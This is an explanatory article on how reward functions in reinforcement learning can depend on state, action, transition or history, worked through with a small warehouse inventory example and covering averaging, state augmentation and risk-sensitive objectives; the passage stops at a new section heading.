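# Defining reward in reinforcement learning: functions of state, action, transition, observation and history

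## The agent, the environment and the place of reward in the model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Most of the theory rests on the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model that came out of operations research in the 1950s, where stock control was among its earliest uses. The model includes a reward but doesn't specify what it should be. A person has to decide what the reward depends on, and that decision affects what the program can learn, how it plans and whether it does what the person wanted.

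Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each discrete time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state.

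*State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) uses the example of a small warehouse, adapted from an older textbook problem. The warehouse holds at most 2 items of a single product. Each morning the manager, who is the agent, counts the stock and decides how many items to order. The order arrives in time for the day's trade. Customers then ask for 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and customers the warehouse cannot serve go elsewhere. Each item sold brings in 8. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, and storage costs 1 for each item in stock at opening time.

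The state s is the morning's stock, which can be 0, 1 or 2 items. The action a is the number of items ordered. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next morning's stock will be s'. If the manager starts with no stock and orders 2 items, the next morning's stock will be 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the manager orders only 1, the chance of having no stock the next morning is 0.75, because a demand of either 1 or 2 uses up the single item.

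An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at one step. The manager counts the stock correctly, so here the observation and the state are the same. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts with the more general case, where the agent gets only a partial or noisy view of a hidden state (a partially observable MDP, or POMDP), and treats the ordinary MDP as the special case where nothing is hidden. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on either the current state alone or the whole history. The choice may be random, with fixed probabilities.

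Authors disagree on whether the history should include past rewards. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, leave them out as redundant because they can be calculated from the past states and actions. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, includes them. Puterman and Chan's argument holds when states and actions determine the reward exactly. If the reward is partly random, past rewards contain information that is missing from the past states and actions.

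Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same body, as in an animal. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know exactly how the reward is computed, because the boundary marks the limit of its control, not its knowledge. In one general picture, Murphy has the agent compute its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal, but when defining the MDP, Murphy has the environment send the reward. Placing the reward computation inside the agent is compatible with placing it outside as long as the part of the machine that chooses actions cannot change the part that computes the reward.

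### Reward as a random outcome of a step

The most general description of a step treats the reward as something that happens, alongside the next state. Sutton and Barto write it as a function of four arguments:

p(s',r|s,a) = the probability that the next state is s' and the reward is r, given state s and action a.

For each s and a these probabilities sum to 1 over all pairs of s' and r. Everything else about the environment follows from them. Summing over rewards gives the transition probabilities, P(s'|s,a) = Σ_r p(s',r|s,a). Two expected rewards follow as well, one for a state and action, the other for a full transition:

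r(s,a) = Σ_r r · Σ_s' p(s',r|s,a)

r(s,a,s') = Σ_r r · p(s',r|s,a) / P(s'|s,a)

The division in the last line conditions the expected reward on the next state being s'. If a transition is impossible, the denominator is zero and the expected reward is undefined.

Suppose the warehouse owner also counts a loss of 1 in goodwill for every customer turned away. The manager starts with no stock and orders 1 item, at a cost of 6. With probability 0.25 nobody comes, the next stock is 1 and the reward is −6. With probability 0.5 one customer comes, the next stock is 0 and the reward is 8 − 6 = 2. With probability 0.25 two customers come, the next stock is again 0, and the reward is 1 because one of them is turned away. So the transition from 0 to 0 can give a reward of either 2 or 1, and its expected reward is (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.75, or about 1.67, which is not the reward on any actual day. Averaging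 over all three cases gives r(0,1) = −0.25.

Published definitions of an MDP differ in which forms of the reward function they include. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) gives only the two-argument reward, which it defines as an expectation. Puterman and Chan give both forms and choose between them according to the application. Ding calls the two forms "interchangeable", which is true for an agent that maximizes only expected total reward, but Ma and Yu show that it is false for a risk-sensitive agent.

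Without the goodwill penalty, the warehouse reward is certain once the transition is known. Ma and Yu write it, in the notation used here, as

r(s,a,s') = 8(s + a − s') − order cost − s,

where the order cost is 4 + 2a if the manager orders anything and 0 otherwise. The term s + a − s' is the number of items sold: what was on the shelf after the delivery, less what remains the next morning. The table gives every possible reward, with its probability in brackets, and the average for each state and action.

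| Stock s | Order a | Reward if s' = 0 | Reward if s' = 1 | Reward if s' = 2 | Average r(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (1) | – | – | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 (0.75) | −6 (0.25) | – | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 (0.25) | 0 (0.5) | −8 (0.25) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 (0.75) | −1 (0.25) | – | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) | −7 (0.25) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 (0.25) | 6 (0.5) | −2 (0.25) | 6 |

The reward depends on all three arguments. If the warehouse starts empty and the order is 2, the reward is 8, 0 or −8, depending on the next morning's stock. If both stocks are 0, the reward is 0, 2 or 8, depending on the order. If nothing is ordered and the next morning's stock is 0, the reward is 0, 7 or 14, depending on the opening stock.

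In some problems, the reward doesn't depend on the next state. In Puterman and Chan's *Examples and Applications* (2021), the operator of a queue pays for the speed of service and the number of jobs waiting, both known when the operator acts. The reward is therefore a function of state and action, with no averaging over next states. The same chapter recommends drawing a timeline of events before writing any formula, which helps because the timing of a charge can change the reward. If the warehouse owner charged storage on the closing stock, the last term of the reward would be s' instead of s, and an unsold order of 2 would cost 10 on the first day instead of 8.

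Sources also differ in how they index rewards by time. Sutton and Barto write R_{t+1} for the reward that follows the action at time t, to stress that the reward and the next state arrive together, while Murphy writes r_t for the same reward. The revenue from Monday's order is therefore labelled Tuesday in Sutton and Barto's notation and Monday in Murphy's. Either convention works on its own, but combining a reward from one source with a formula from another can easily discount every reward by one step too many. This scales every value by the same factor, so the ranking of policies does not change. Shifting only some of the rewards, such as revenue but not costs, can change which policy looks best. The notation r(s,a,s') avoids the problem because it specifies the transition and needs no time index.

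### What the Markov property demands of the state

A process is Markov if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto read this as a restriction on the state rather than a claim about the world: the state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. Puterman and Chan are more explicit about reward, requiring that the state and chosen action fully specify the rewards as well as the transition probabilities.

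Stock alone meets this standard in the warehouse only because each day's demand is independent of the previous day's. If high demand on Monday lowered demand on Tuesday, the state would also have to contain Monday's demand. If orders took two days to arrive, it would have to contain the items in transit. If the owner paid a bonus for three profitable days in a row, stock would still be enough to predict the next day's stock, but it would no longer determine the reward.

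As Murphy notes, one can always restore the Markov property by putting the entire past into the state, so in principle the assumption doesn't limit which problems can be modelled. But the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with time, and an agent that treats each one as a new state never meets the same state twice. It is therefore useful to find the smallest state that still has the Markov property.

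Ding notes that when the transition and reward functions are both Markov and stationary (unchanging over time), some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The manager then needs just three instructions, one for each stock level, and no record of the past.

### Signal, function and return

People use the word "reward" for at least two things, and often for a third. The reward signal is the number received at one step: Tuesday's 7. The reward function is the rule that produces that number, or its expected value, from chosen variables: the formula above. The return is the sum of rewards over time, and it is the return whose expected value the agent tries to maximise. In Sutton and Barto's notation,

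G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum stays finite even if the process never ends. For example, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after any given step.

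An exercise in Sutton and Barto shows why the definition of the return matters as well as the reward function. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot does not improve. Every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes, so the return does not favour faster escapes. Discounting fixes this without changing the reward function. By Murphy's figures, with γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze also works, because it gives the shortest escape the highest return even without discounting.

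The value function v_π(s) is the expected return from state s under a policy π. (A version for actions, q_π(s,a), fixes the first action and follows π afterwards.) Since a return is one reward plus a discounted return from the next step on, values at neighbouring states constrain each other. That constraint is the Bellman equation:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a) [r + γv_π(s')],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s.

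Suppose γ = 0.95 and a manager always fills the warehouse, ordering 2, 1 or 0 items when the stock is 0, 1 or 2. Trading then starts each day with 2 items, so the next morning's stock is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whatever happened before. From the table, the average rewards in the three states under this policy are 0, 1 and 6, and their mean weighted by these probabilities is 2. If m is the average value of the next morning's state, then m = 2 + 0.95m, so m = 40. The value of each state is its average reward plus 0.95m = 38, which gives 38, 39 and 44.

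This manager could do better. With 1 item in stock, ordering nothing today and returning to the old habit tomorrow is worth 5 + 0.95 × (0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 39), about 41.3, which beats 39. To find the best policy, one replaces the average over actions in the Bellman equation with a maximum:

v*(s) = max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γv*(s')].

In the warehouse, the best policy is to order 2 items when the stock is 0 and nothing otherwise, and the values rise to about 55.9, 58.8 and 61.9. When the warehouse is empty, all three possible orders have an average immediate reward of 0, so a manager with γ = 0 would be indifferent among them. If the manager follows the best policy from the next day on, ordering 0, 1 or 2 items is worth about 53.1, 53.8 and 55.9 respectively. These values differ only because the orders affect the next morning's stock differently.

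A problem with three states gives three equations, which a person can solve by hand. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so learning methods have to approximate the solution from experience. In both cases the reward is given, and a mistake in it carries over to the policy.

### What a reward's author has to decide

Small changes to this simple warehouse example raise most of the questions involved in defining a reward. Should the reward depend on the stock alone, on the stock and the order, or on the next morning's stock as well? Can any Markov reward express what the owner wants? If the owner cares about a pattern over several days, what history must the state include? When theft makes the morning count unreliable, should the reward depend on the true stock or the count? Will the manager see the true reward or only a proxy? Does the reward rule stay the same from month to month? Could the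 owner add a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which orders are best? If the owner cannot state a reward but employs someone who runs the warehouse well, can an observer infer one from that person's orders? When the agent is a language model writing a reply, what are the state, the action and the step to which the reward belongs?

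## Choosing between rewards on states, actions and transitions

The warehouse's daily reward has three parts. The storage charge depends only on the morning's stock, and the order cost only on the order. Sales revenue, 8(s + a − s'), depends on both and on the next morning's stock. The sum is a reward on transitions, r(s,a,s'), but much of the theory and software assumes a reward on states and actions, r(s,a), or on states alone, r(s). You can always convert r(s,a,s') into either shorter form, usually by replacing the reward with an average. Averaging is harmless if the owner wants the highest expected return and demand stays the same, but it can mislead if demand shifts or the owner cares about risk.

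### Three Bellman equations

*Exercise 17.6*, from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, asks students to write the Bellman optimality equation for each form and then convert between them. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works through the answers. In the notation used here, the equations are:

r(s): v*(s) = r(s) + γ max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v*(s')

r(s,a): v*(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v*(s')]

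r(s,a,s'): v*(s) = max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γ v*(s')]

In the first equation, the reward is outside the maximum. The agent receives the same immediate reward whichever action it takes, so an action matters only through the states it leads to. In the second, the reward is inside the maximum, so the agent can be rewarded or penalized for the action itself. In the third, the reward is also inside the sum over next states, so the same action can earn different rewards depending on which state follows.

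The reward function for the can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* needs the state, action and next state as arguments. The robot's battery is either high or low. If it searches for cans on a low battery and the battery lasts, the reward is the expected number of cans. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. The next state distinguishes the two cases, because the battery is low after a successful search and high after a rescue. The action matters too, because the robot can also get from low to high by going home to recharge, for a reward of 0.

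*T-Learning* (2012) proposes another form, r(s,s'), which includes the next state but not the action. This works when the reward depends only on the two states. It would fail for the robot, where the move from low to high is worth −3 or 0, and for the warehouse, where a move from stock 0 to stock 0 is worth 0, 2 or 8.

A reward on states also doesn't specify whether the agent collects it in the current state or on arriving in the next one. If v(s) is the value when rewards come on arrival, the value when they come in the current state is r(s) + γv(s). The agent can't influence the reward of the state it starts in, so the two conventions rank policies the same way. But mixing them up in code can still ruin a task. Suppose the exit of a maze has a reward of 1 and the program ends the episode as soon as the robot enters the exit. If the program computes rewards from the state before each move,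 the robot never collects that reward.

### Averaging over the next state

To turn r(s,a,s') into r(s,a), multiply the reward for each next state by the probability of that state and add up the results:

r̄(s,a) = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s')

For example, r̄(0,2) = 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−8) = 0. Replacing each of the three rewards with 0 is an example of S'-redistribution, which changes how the reward varies with the next state but keeps its average the same under the current transition probabilities.

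Averaging preserves the expected return of every policy, including policies that use the whole history, because the expected reward for taking action a in state s is r̄(s,a) whatever happened earlier. The value functions and optimal policies therefore stay the same too.

The manager who always orders up to 2 items provides a check. With γ = 0.95, the averaged rewards at stock 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 6, and the values are 38, 39 and 44. With the transition reward, the value at stock 0 is the average of three sums, each made up of a reward and a discounted next value:

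- next stock 0, probability 0.25: 8 + 0.95 × 38 = 44.1
- next stock 1, probability 0.5: 0 + 0.95 × 39 = 37.05
- next stock 2, probability 0.25: −8 + 0.95 × 44 = 33.8

Their average is again 38. Every reward is 1 higher from stock 1 and 6 higher from stock 2, while the probabilities of the next stock stay the same, so the other two values are 39 and 44, as before.

*A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a reward averaged over next states is enough under most definitions of optimality, but some criteria require a reward that depends on the next state. Averaging changes the rewards the agent receives. In the warehouse example, an agent given averaged rewards never receives a reward of 8 for ordering 2 items at stock 0, even on a day when both items sell.

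### What each form changes for planning and learning

Value iteration is a planning method that solves the Bellman optimality equation. It starts with a guess for the values, usually 0, and in each sweep puts the current values into the right-hand side to get the next ones. In the warehouse, the first sweep gives 0, 5 and 6, the highest averaged reward at each stock level. In the second sweep, an order of 2 at stock 0 is worth 0 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 6) = 3.8 with the averaged reward. The transition reward gives the same value, 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.75 + 0.25 × (−8 + 5.7) = 3.8. A planner can therefore average once at the start and use the result in every sweep. This saves memory, because the warehouse has 14 possible transitions but only 6 state-action pairs. A reward on states would require storing only 3 numbers, and each sweep would add r(s) after picking the best action.

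Q-learning needs neither a reward function nor transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate q(s,a) of the value of each action in each state, and after every step it updates the estimate using the reward r that it has just received:

q(s,a) ← q(s,a) + α[r + γ max_a' q(s',a') − q(s,a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action, the estimates converge to the expected values. These are the same whether the environment gives rewards of 8, 0 and −8 or always gives 0. Q-learning in effect averages the rewards, so a designer who writes r(s,a,s') doesn't have to convert it to r(s,a) first. The drawback, as Ma and Yu point out, is that an agent that uses these estimates to judge risk is judging the risk of the averaged problem.

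The form of the reward affects how noisy the updates are. To evaluate a fixed policy, *T-Learning* gives the standard rule, TD(0), which moves V(s) towards the target r + γV(s'). For the manager at stock 0, the targets with the transition reward are the three sums above, 44.1, 37.05 and 33.8, with a standard deviation of 3.8. With the averaged reward, they are 36.1, 37.05 and 41.8, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Both sets average 38, but the averaged reward makes the updates less noisy.

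*Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns this into a method by training a regression to predict the reward from the state and using the prediction in place of the sampled reward in the update. The method is meant for rewards corrupted by random noise, which is where it makes most sense. If the reward's randomness comes from the next state, averaging can make the updates noisier. Suppose a coin decides whether a customer pays 1 today or 1/γ tomorrow. The target is 1 in both cases, because tomorrow's payment is discounted by γ. If today's payment is replaced with its average of 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 or 1.5. A prediction from the state alone also depends on the policy. At stock 1, it would be 5 for a manager who orders nothing and 1 for a manager who orders one item, so the agent has to relearn it as its behaviour changes.

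Other agents estimate a reward model and then plan with it. In the warehouse, one observation of a transition is enough to learn its reward exactly, but learning r(s,a) takes many more. The reward for ordering 2 at stock 0 has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so the agent needs 128 visits to bring the standard error down to 0.5. If the agent estimates the transition probabilities from the same visits, the transition form doesn't remove this error, because weighting the rewards by those estimates gives the plain average of the rewards it saw. The form helps when the probabilities come from elsewhere, such as a demand forecast or sales on days with a different opening stock. It can also be easier to write down when the transition probabilities are unknown. The warehouse owner, for example, knows the price of an item but not how many customers will come.

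### Moving the reward onto the state

Averaging r(s,a,s') over next states gives r(s,a), but r(s,a) can't always be reduced to r(s). When stock is 1, the averaged reward is 5 for ordering nothing and 1 for ordering one item, so no function of stock alone can match both values. State augmentation fixes this by adding variables to the state until the reward is a function of the state alone.

Busa's answer to the exercise does this by splitting each step in two. Action a in state s leads first to a "pre-state", one for each combination of s, a and s', with probability P(s'|s,a) and reward 0. The pre-state has a single action, which always leads to s' and pays γ^(−1/2) r(s,a,s'). The new discount factor is γ^(1/2), so that two half-steps discount by γ in total. The value of taking a and reaching s' is then

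0 + γ^(1/2) [γ^(−1/2) r(s,a,s') + γ^(1/2) v(s')] = r(s,a,s') + γv(s'),

exactly as in the original problem. For the warehouse, the new discount factor is about 0.975 and a reward of 8 becomes about 8.21. Busa presents this as a conversion to r(s,a) and leaves the further step to r(s) as a repeat of the same idea. The repeat is unnecessary, since ordinary states always pay 0 and each pre-state has only one action. The reward already depends on the state alone.

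Ma and Yu keep the original time steps but redefine the state. Their construction also covers rewards that are random even when the transition is known. Each new state combines the latest transition with the reward j it produced, written (s,a,j,s'). From there, action a' leads to (s',a',j',s'') with probability P(s''|s',a') times the probability that the transition from s' to s'' under a' produces reward j'. The reward for each new state is the j it contains. Because no transition has happened at the start, the construction adds one starting state with reward 0 for each original state.

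Every reward now arrives one step late, so the agent discounts it one extra time. Dividing all rewards by γ corrects this. Suppose the manager starts with no stock, orders two units and sells one, for a reward of 0, and then orders one and sells two, for a reward of 9. The original return over these two days is 0 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. In the augmented process, the rewards are 0 at the start, then 0, then 9/0.95, or about 9.47. Discounting the last reward twice gives 0.9025 × 9.47 = 8.55.

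They prove that every policy in the original MDP has a counterpart in the augmented MDP with the same return distribution. The counterpart applies the original policy to s', the last part of the new state, and ignores the rest. The proof pairs each path through the original MDP with a path through the augmented MDP and shows by induction that the two have equal probability. The transformation therefore preserves the sequence of rewards as well as its mean, apart from the delay and the rescaling.

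Moving the reward from transitions to states enlarges the state space. Ma and Yu count |S|²|A||J| + |S| states after the change, up from |S|, where |J| is the number of possible rewards. The warehouse has 3 states, 3 order sizes and 13 distinct rewards, which gives 354 states. Only 17 of these can occur, one for each of the 14 possible transitions and each of the 3 starting states. If the policy is fixed and the transition determines the reward, pairs (s,s') are enough, and the manager who orders up to 2 needs 9 of them.

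*Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019) reduces the number of states further by merging equivalent ones. Two augmented states (s,a,j,s') are equivalent if they share j and s', because they then have the same reward and the same future, which depends only on s'. This helps more when rewards repeat often. In the warehouse, no two transitions share both the next stock and the reward, so no states can be merged.

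| Conversion | States in the warehouse | Expected return | Distribution of the return | Reward after demand changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over s' | 3 | preserved | changed | needs a new average |
| Pre-state for each transition | 17 | preserved | preserved | still correct |
| Latest transition as the state | 17 | preserved | preserved | still correct |

### When the transition probabilities change

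The averaged reward depends on the transition probabilities used to compute it. Suppose demand rises, so that 0, 1 or 2 customers come with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Prices and costs haven't changed, so r(s,a,s') is still correct. But the mean reward for ordering 2 at stock 0 is now 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−8) = 3.2. A program that stored the old average will keep using 0 even if it learns the new probabilities perfectly.

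With the new probabilities and the old averages, the planner estimates the value of an empty warehouse at about 37.6, when the true value is about 89.8. In this case the error doesn't change the resulting policy, which is to order 2 at stock 0 and nothing otherwise.

The result is worse if demand slumps and the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 customers become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Ordering 2 at stock 0 then loses 5.6 on average on the first day, and the best policy from an empty warehouse is never to order, which gives a return of 0. The old averages still put the first day's reward at 0 and the later rewards from holding stock at 5 or 6. A planner that uses them with the new probabilities produces a policy of ordering 2 whenever the warehouse is empty and forecasts a return of about 93.7. The policy's true expected return is about −11.5.

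The same thing can happen to the can-collecting robot. If a search finds 2 cans on average, a rescue gives a reward of −3, and the low battery lasts with probability 0.9, the averaged reward for searching is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. If an ageing battery lasts only half the time, the average falls to −0.5, although the reward for a rescue is still −3.

A reward on transitions remains correct when the dynamics change only if the transition determines the reward. With the goodwill penalty, the three-argument reward for staying at stock 0 after an order of 1 is an average of 2 (one customer) and 1 (two customers), about 1.67 under the old demand. Under the higher demand above, it is (0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or about 1.44. To write a reward that holds under both demands, the owner would have to record the day's demand in the next state. Similarly, an observer who infers only an averaged reward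 from behaviour may be unable to use it in any other environment.

### When the spread of the return matters

Two policies can have the same expected return but very different risks. A warehouse owner with a loan to repay may accept a slightly lower average return to reduce the chance of a bad year. A risk-sensitive objective depends on the distribution of the return, not just its mean, and averaging the reward changes that distribution.

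The variance of the return shows by how much. For a fixed policy and a reward on states, Ma and Yu use a formula that Sobel published in 1982:

θ(s) = Σ_s' P(s'|s) [r(s) + γv(s')]² − v(s)²

ψ(s) = θ(s) + γ² Σ_s' P(s'|s) ψ(s')

Here θ(s) is the variance that comes from not knowing the next state, and ψ(s) is the variance of the return. The second line adds the variance of the return from the next state onward, discounted by γ². For a reward on transitions, r(s,s') replaces r(s) inside the bracket, which gives the same result as applying Sobel's formula to the augmented process.

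For the manager who orders up to 2, the sums from stock 0 are 44.1, 37.05 and 33.8 with the transition reward. They differ from their mean of 38 by 6.1, −0.95 and −4.2, so

θ = 0.25 × 6.1² + 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.25 × 4.2² = 14.16.

Starting from stock 1 or 2 shifts all three sums by the same amount, so θ and ψ are each the same in every state. The second line becomes ψ = θ + 0.9025ψ, which gives ψ = 14.16/0.0975 = 145.3. The standard deviation of the return is about 12.1.

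With the averaged reward, the sums are 36.1, 37.05 and 41.8. They differ from the mean by −1.9, −0.95 and 3.8, so

θ = 0.25 × 1.9² + 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.25 × 3.8² = 4.96.

This gives ψ = 4.96/0.0975 = 50.9, so the standard deviation is about 7.1. Averaging the reward leaves the mean at 38 but reduces the standard deviation by about 40%. If the return is roughly normal, as Ma and Yu assume, the chance that it falls below 25 is about 14% with the real reward and about 3% with the averaged reward.

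Ma and Yu tested the averaged reward and the augmented process against simulation, with the same policy and discount factor. They simulated the warehouse for 1,000 steps, repeated this 50 times and averaged the resulting return distributions. They compared the result with two normal curves, one with the mean and variance from the averaged reward and the other with those from the augmented process. The error, measured as the largest vertical gap between cumulative distributions, was 0.145 for the averaged reward and 0.012 for the augmented process. Since the second error is so small, the normal approximation was probably adequate here, so most of the first error must come from averaging.

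They then turned to Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance. One version is the highest probability, over the available policies, that the return exceeds a fixed threshold. They computed this probability for every threshold by checking all the deterministic policies. With the averaged reward, the probability was wrong by up to 0.150, so an owner might believe that a target had a 90% chance of success when the true figure was 75%.

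Ma and Yu explain the narrower distribution by analysis of variance. Averaging removes the variation among rewards that share a state and leaves only the variation between states. This is correct for a single reward but incomplete for a return, because a reward can be correlated with what follows it. At stock 0, the reward has a variance of 32 and the discounted next value a variance of 4.96, but their sum has a variance of only 14.16. The two are negatively correlated because strong sales today leave less to sell tomorrow. If that correlation is strong enough, averaging makes the return more variable. In the coin example, the original return is always 1, but the averaged version gives 0.5 or 1.5.

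Averaging can also change the probability of reaching a target total, even when the best expected total stays the same. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) gives an example of a warehouse run for two days, with no storage charge, no discounting and a payment of 1 for each item left at the end. The best expected total is 6.5625 with either the real reward or the averaged one. The highest achievable probability of making at least 9 is 0.3125 with the real reward and 0.1875 with the averaged reward.

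No path contributes to both numbers. In the averaged problem, ordering 2 on the first day always pays 0, so the only way to reach 9 is to have no customers that day and start the second with a full warehouse, worth 8 on average plus any leftover stock. In the real problem, a first day without customers loses 8, and even selling both items the next day brings the total only to 8, so reaching 9 requires a sale on the first day. The averaged calculation gives no chance of reaching 9 after such a sale, whatever is ordered next, so it provides no guidance about that order. If the program breaks ties by ordering nothing, its true probability of reaching 9 is zero.

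A randomised policy adds another average, this time over actions. If a manager with one item in stock tosses a fair coin to choose between ordering nothing and ordering one item, the reward for that state under the policy is 3, the average of 5 and 1. Averaging over actions removes more of the variation in reward. Ma and Yu's augmented state avoids this loss by including the action.

### States that carry the accumulated return

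Knowing the correct distribution for a given policy is not enough to identify the best policy. Under a risk-sensitive objective, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. In the two-day warehouse with a target of 7.5, the second morning may begin with no stock. If the manager made 8 on the first day, they should order nothing and keep the 8. If they made 2, they can reach the target only by ordering 2 items and selling both. The stock is 0 in both cases, so no policy based on stock alone can make both choices.

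Ma and Yu's 2016 paper describes an established solution, in which the state includes both the current stock and the total reward so far. The new reward is 0 until the end, when it is 1 if the total has reached the target and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of reaching the target, so ordinary planning methods can maximise it. The total has to add up the actual rewards, because using their averages would bring back the error.

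An agent may need to store both the total and the latest transition. The total lets its policy respond to how lucky it has been so far, while the transition lets a method that accepts only state rewards use the real reward sequence.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the modern use of the idea to Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 work on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. They showed that the search for an optimal policy could be limited to policies that use the state and the accumulated cost, instead of the far larger set that use the whole history. Later work extended the result to other utility functions and risk measures.

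Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop a general theory. They call the accumulated quantity "stock", which has nothing to do with items on a shelf; here it is c. After each reward, c becomes

c' = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ puts past rewards on the same scale as future ones. Suppose c starts at 0 and γ is 0.95. A reward of 8 makes c 8.42, and a reward of −8 the next day makes it 0.44. Discounted to the first day, the two rewards total 8 − 0.95 × 8 = 0.4, and dividing by 0.95² also gives 0.44. After t steps, c plus the remaining return equals the sum of the starting c and the full return, divided by γᵗ. An agent that controls the distribution of the first sum therefore controls that of the second, provided that rescaling by the discount factor does not change which distributions the objective prefers.

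Their planning method keeps a whole return distribution for each pair of state and c, whereas ordinary value iteration keeps one expected value. It can optimise expected utilities and CVaR, and it can hold several quantities near set targets, as a body does with temperature and energy. Pires and colleagues also prove that the distributional method can solve some objectives that classic dynamic programming cannot, even with c in the state. They built a deep learning agent on these principles and tested it on grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach various specific scores within a range, with the initial c setting the target.

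Other recent work uses variants of the same variable. *R2L* (2025) stores the return still needed to pass a threshold and runs Q-learning on the enlarged state to maximise the chance of passing it. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks total cost, because with a nonlinear risk measure the problem can't be split into steps in the usual way. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) learns from stored data and gives the agent a budget that falls by each reward received, b' = b − r. The algorithm has to choose the initial budget as well as the policy.

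The accumulated return makes problems harder to solve. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Restricting the totals to a grid limits this growth but introduces some approximation error. Learning is also slower when the only informative reward comes at the end of an episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that earlier methods often handled this by capping rewards or using specially designed training schedules, and it proposes spreading the signal over time.

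Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose policy depends on accumulated reward still needs rewards after it has finished learning, unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy. If a robot trained with thermal cameras or motion sensors that measured its reward, it would have to keep them.

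A learned reward model can replace the missing measurements, but it again averages over different rewards. Vamplew and Foale's example has two objectives, and the utility of an episode is the smaller of the two totals. One first action gives (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent can then choose a second reward of (0,4) or (4,0). If it knows what it received first, it picks the other and always ends with a utility of 4. A reward model trained on the transitions returns the average, (2,2), in both cases, so the agent has to guess and its mean utility is 2. Even r(s,a,s') can't distinguish the two cases, because the same transition can give either reward. Another first action leads to a certain total of (3,3), which has a utility of 3 and is therefore better for an agent that can't see its rewards. Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the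 reward model from the start if real rewards will not be available later.

### Choosing a form

A sensible default is to write the reward as a function of the smallest set of variables that determines the reward actually received. A maze that rewards only being at the exit needs r(s). A queue in which the operator pays for speed and waiting jobs needs r(s,a). The warehouse needs r(s,a,s'), plus the day's demand if the goodwill penalty is included. The owner should keep this full form in the code and records even if the planner uses an average, and should recompute the average whenever the transition probabilities change.

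An agent that maximises expected return does not need an augmented state, which would only add work. If the objective depends on the spread of returns, the owner should calculate that spread from the actual rewards. The state should include the latest transition only if the chosen method requires a reward on states, and the accumulated return if the policy should change after rewards that are higher or lower than expected.

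Logged data can show that the wrong form of reward was chosen. If rewards for the same state and action vary with the next state, r(s,a) is an average, which may or may not matter for the task. If rewards still vary for the same full transition, the cause is either randomness or a variable missing from the state, and the error of a reward model trained on transitions will level off above zero however much data it gets. If a planner predicts next states well but returns badly after the environment changes, it is probably using an r(s,a) averaged over the old transition probabilities. If simulated returns match the forecast mean but not the forecast spread, the risk calculation probably used averaged rewards. If an agent overuses actions that should be penalized, its reward may depend only on states and so omit the penalty.

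## Testing whether a task can be written as a Markov reward

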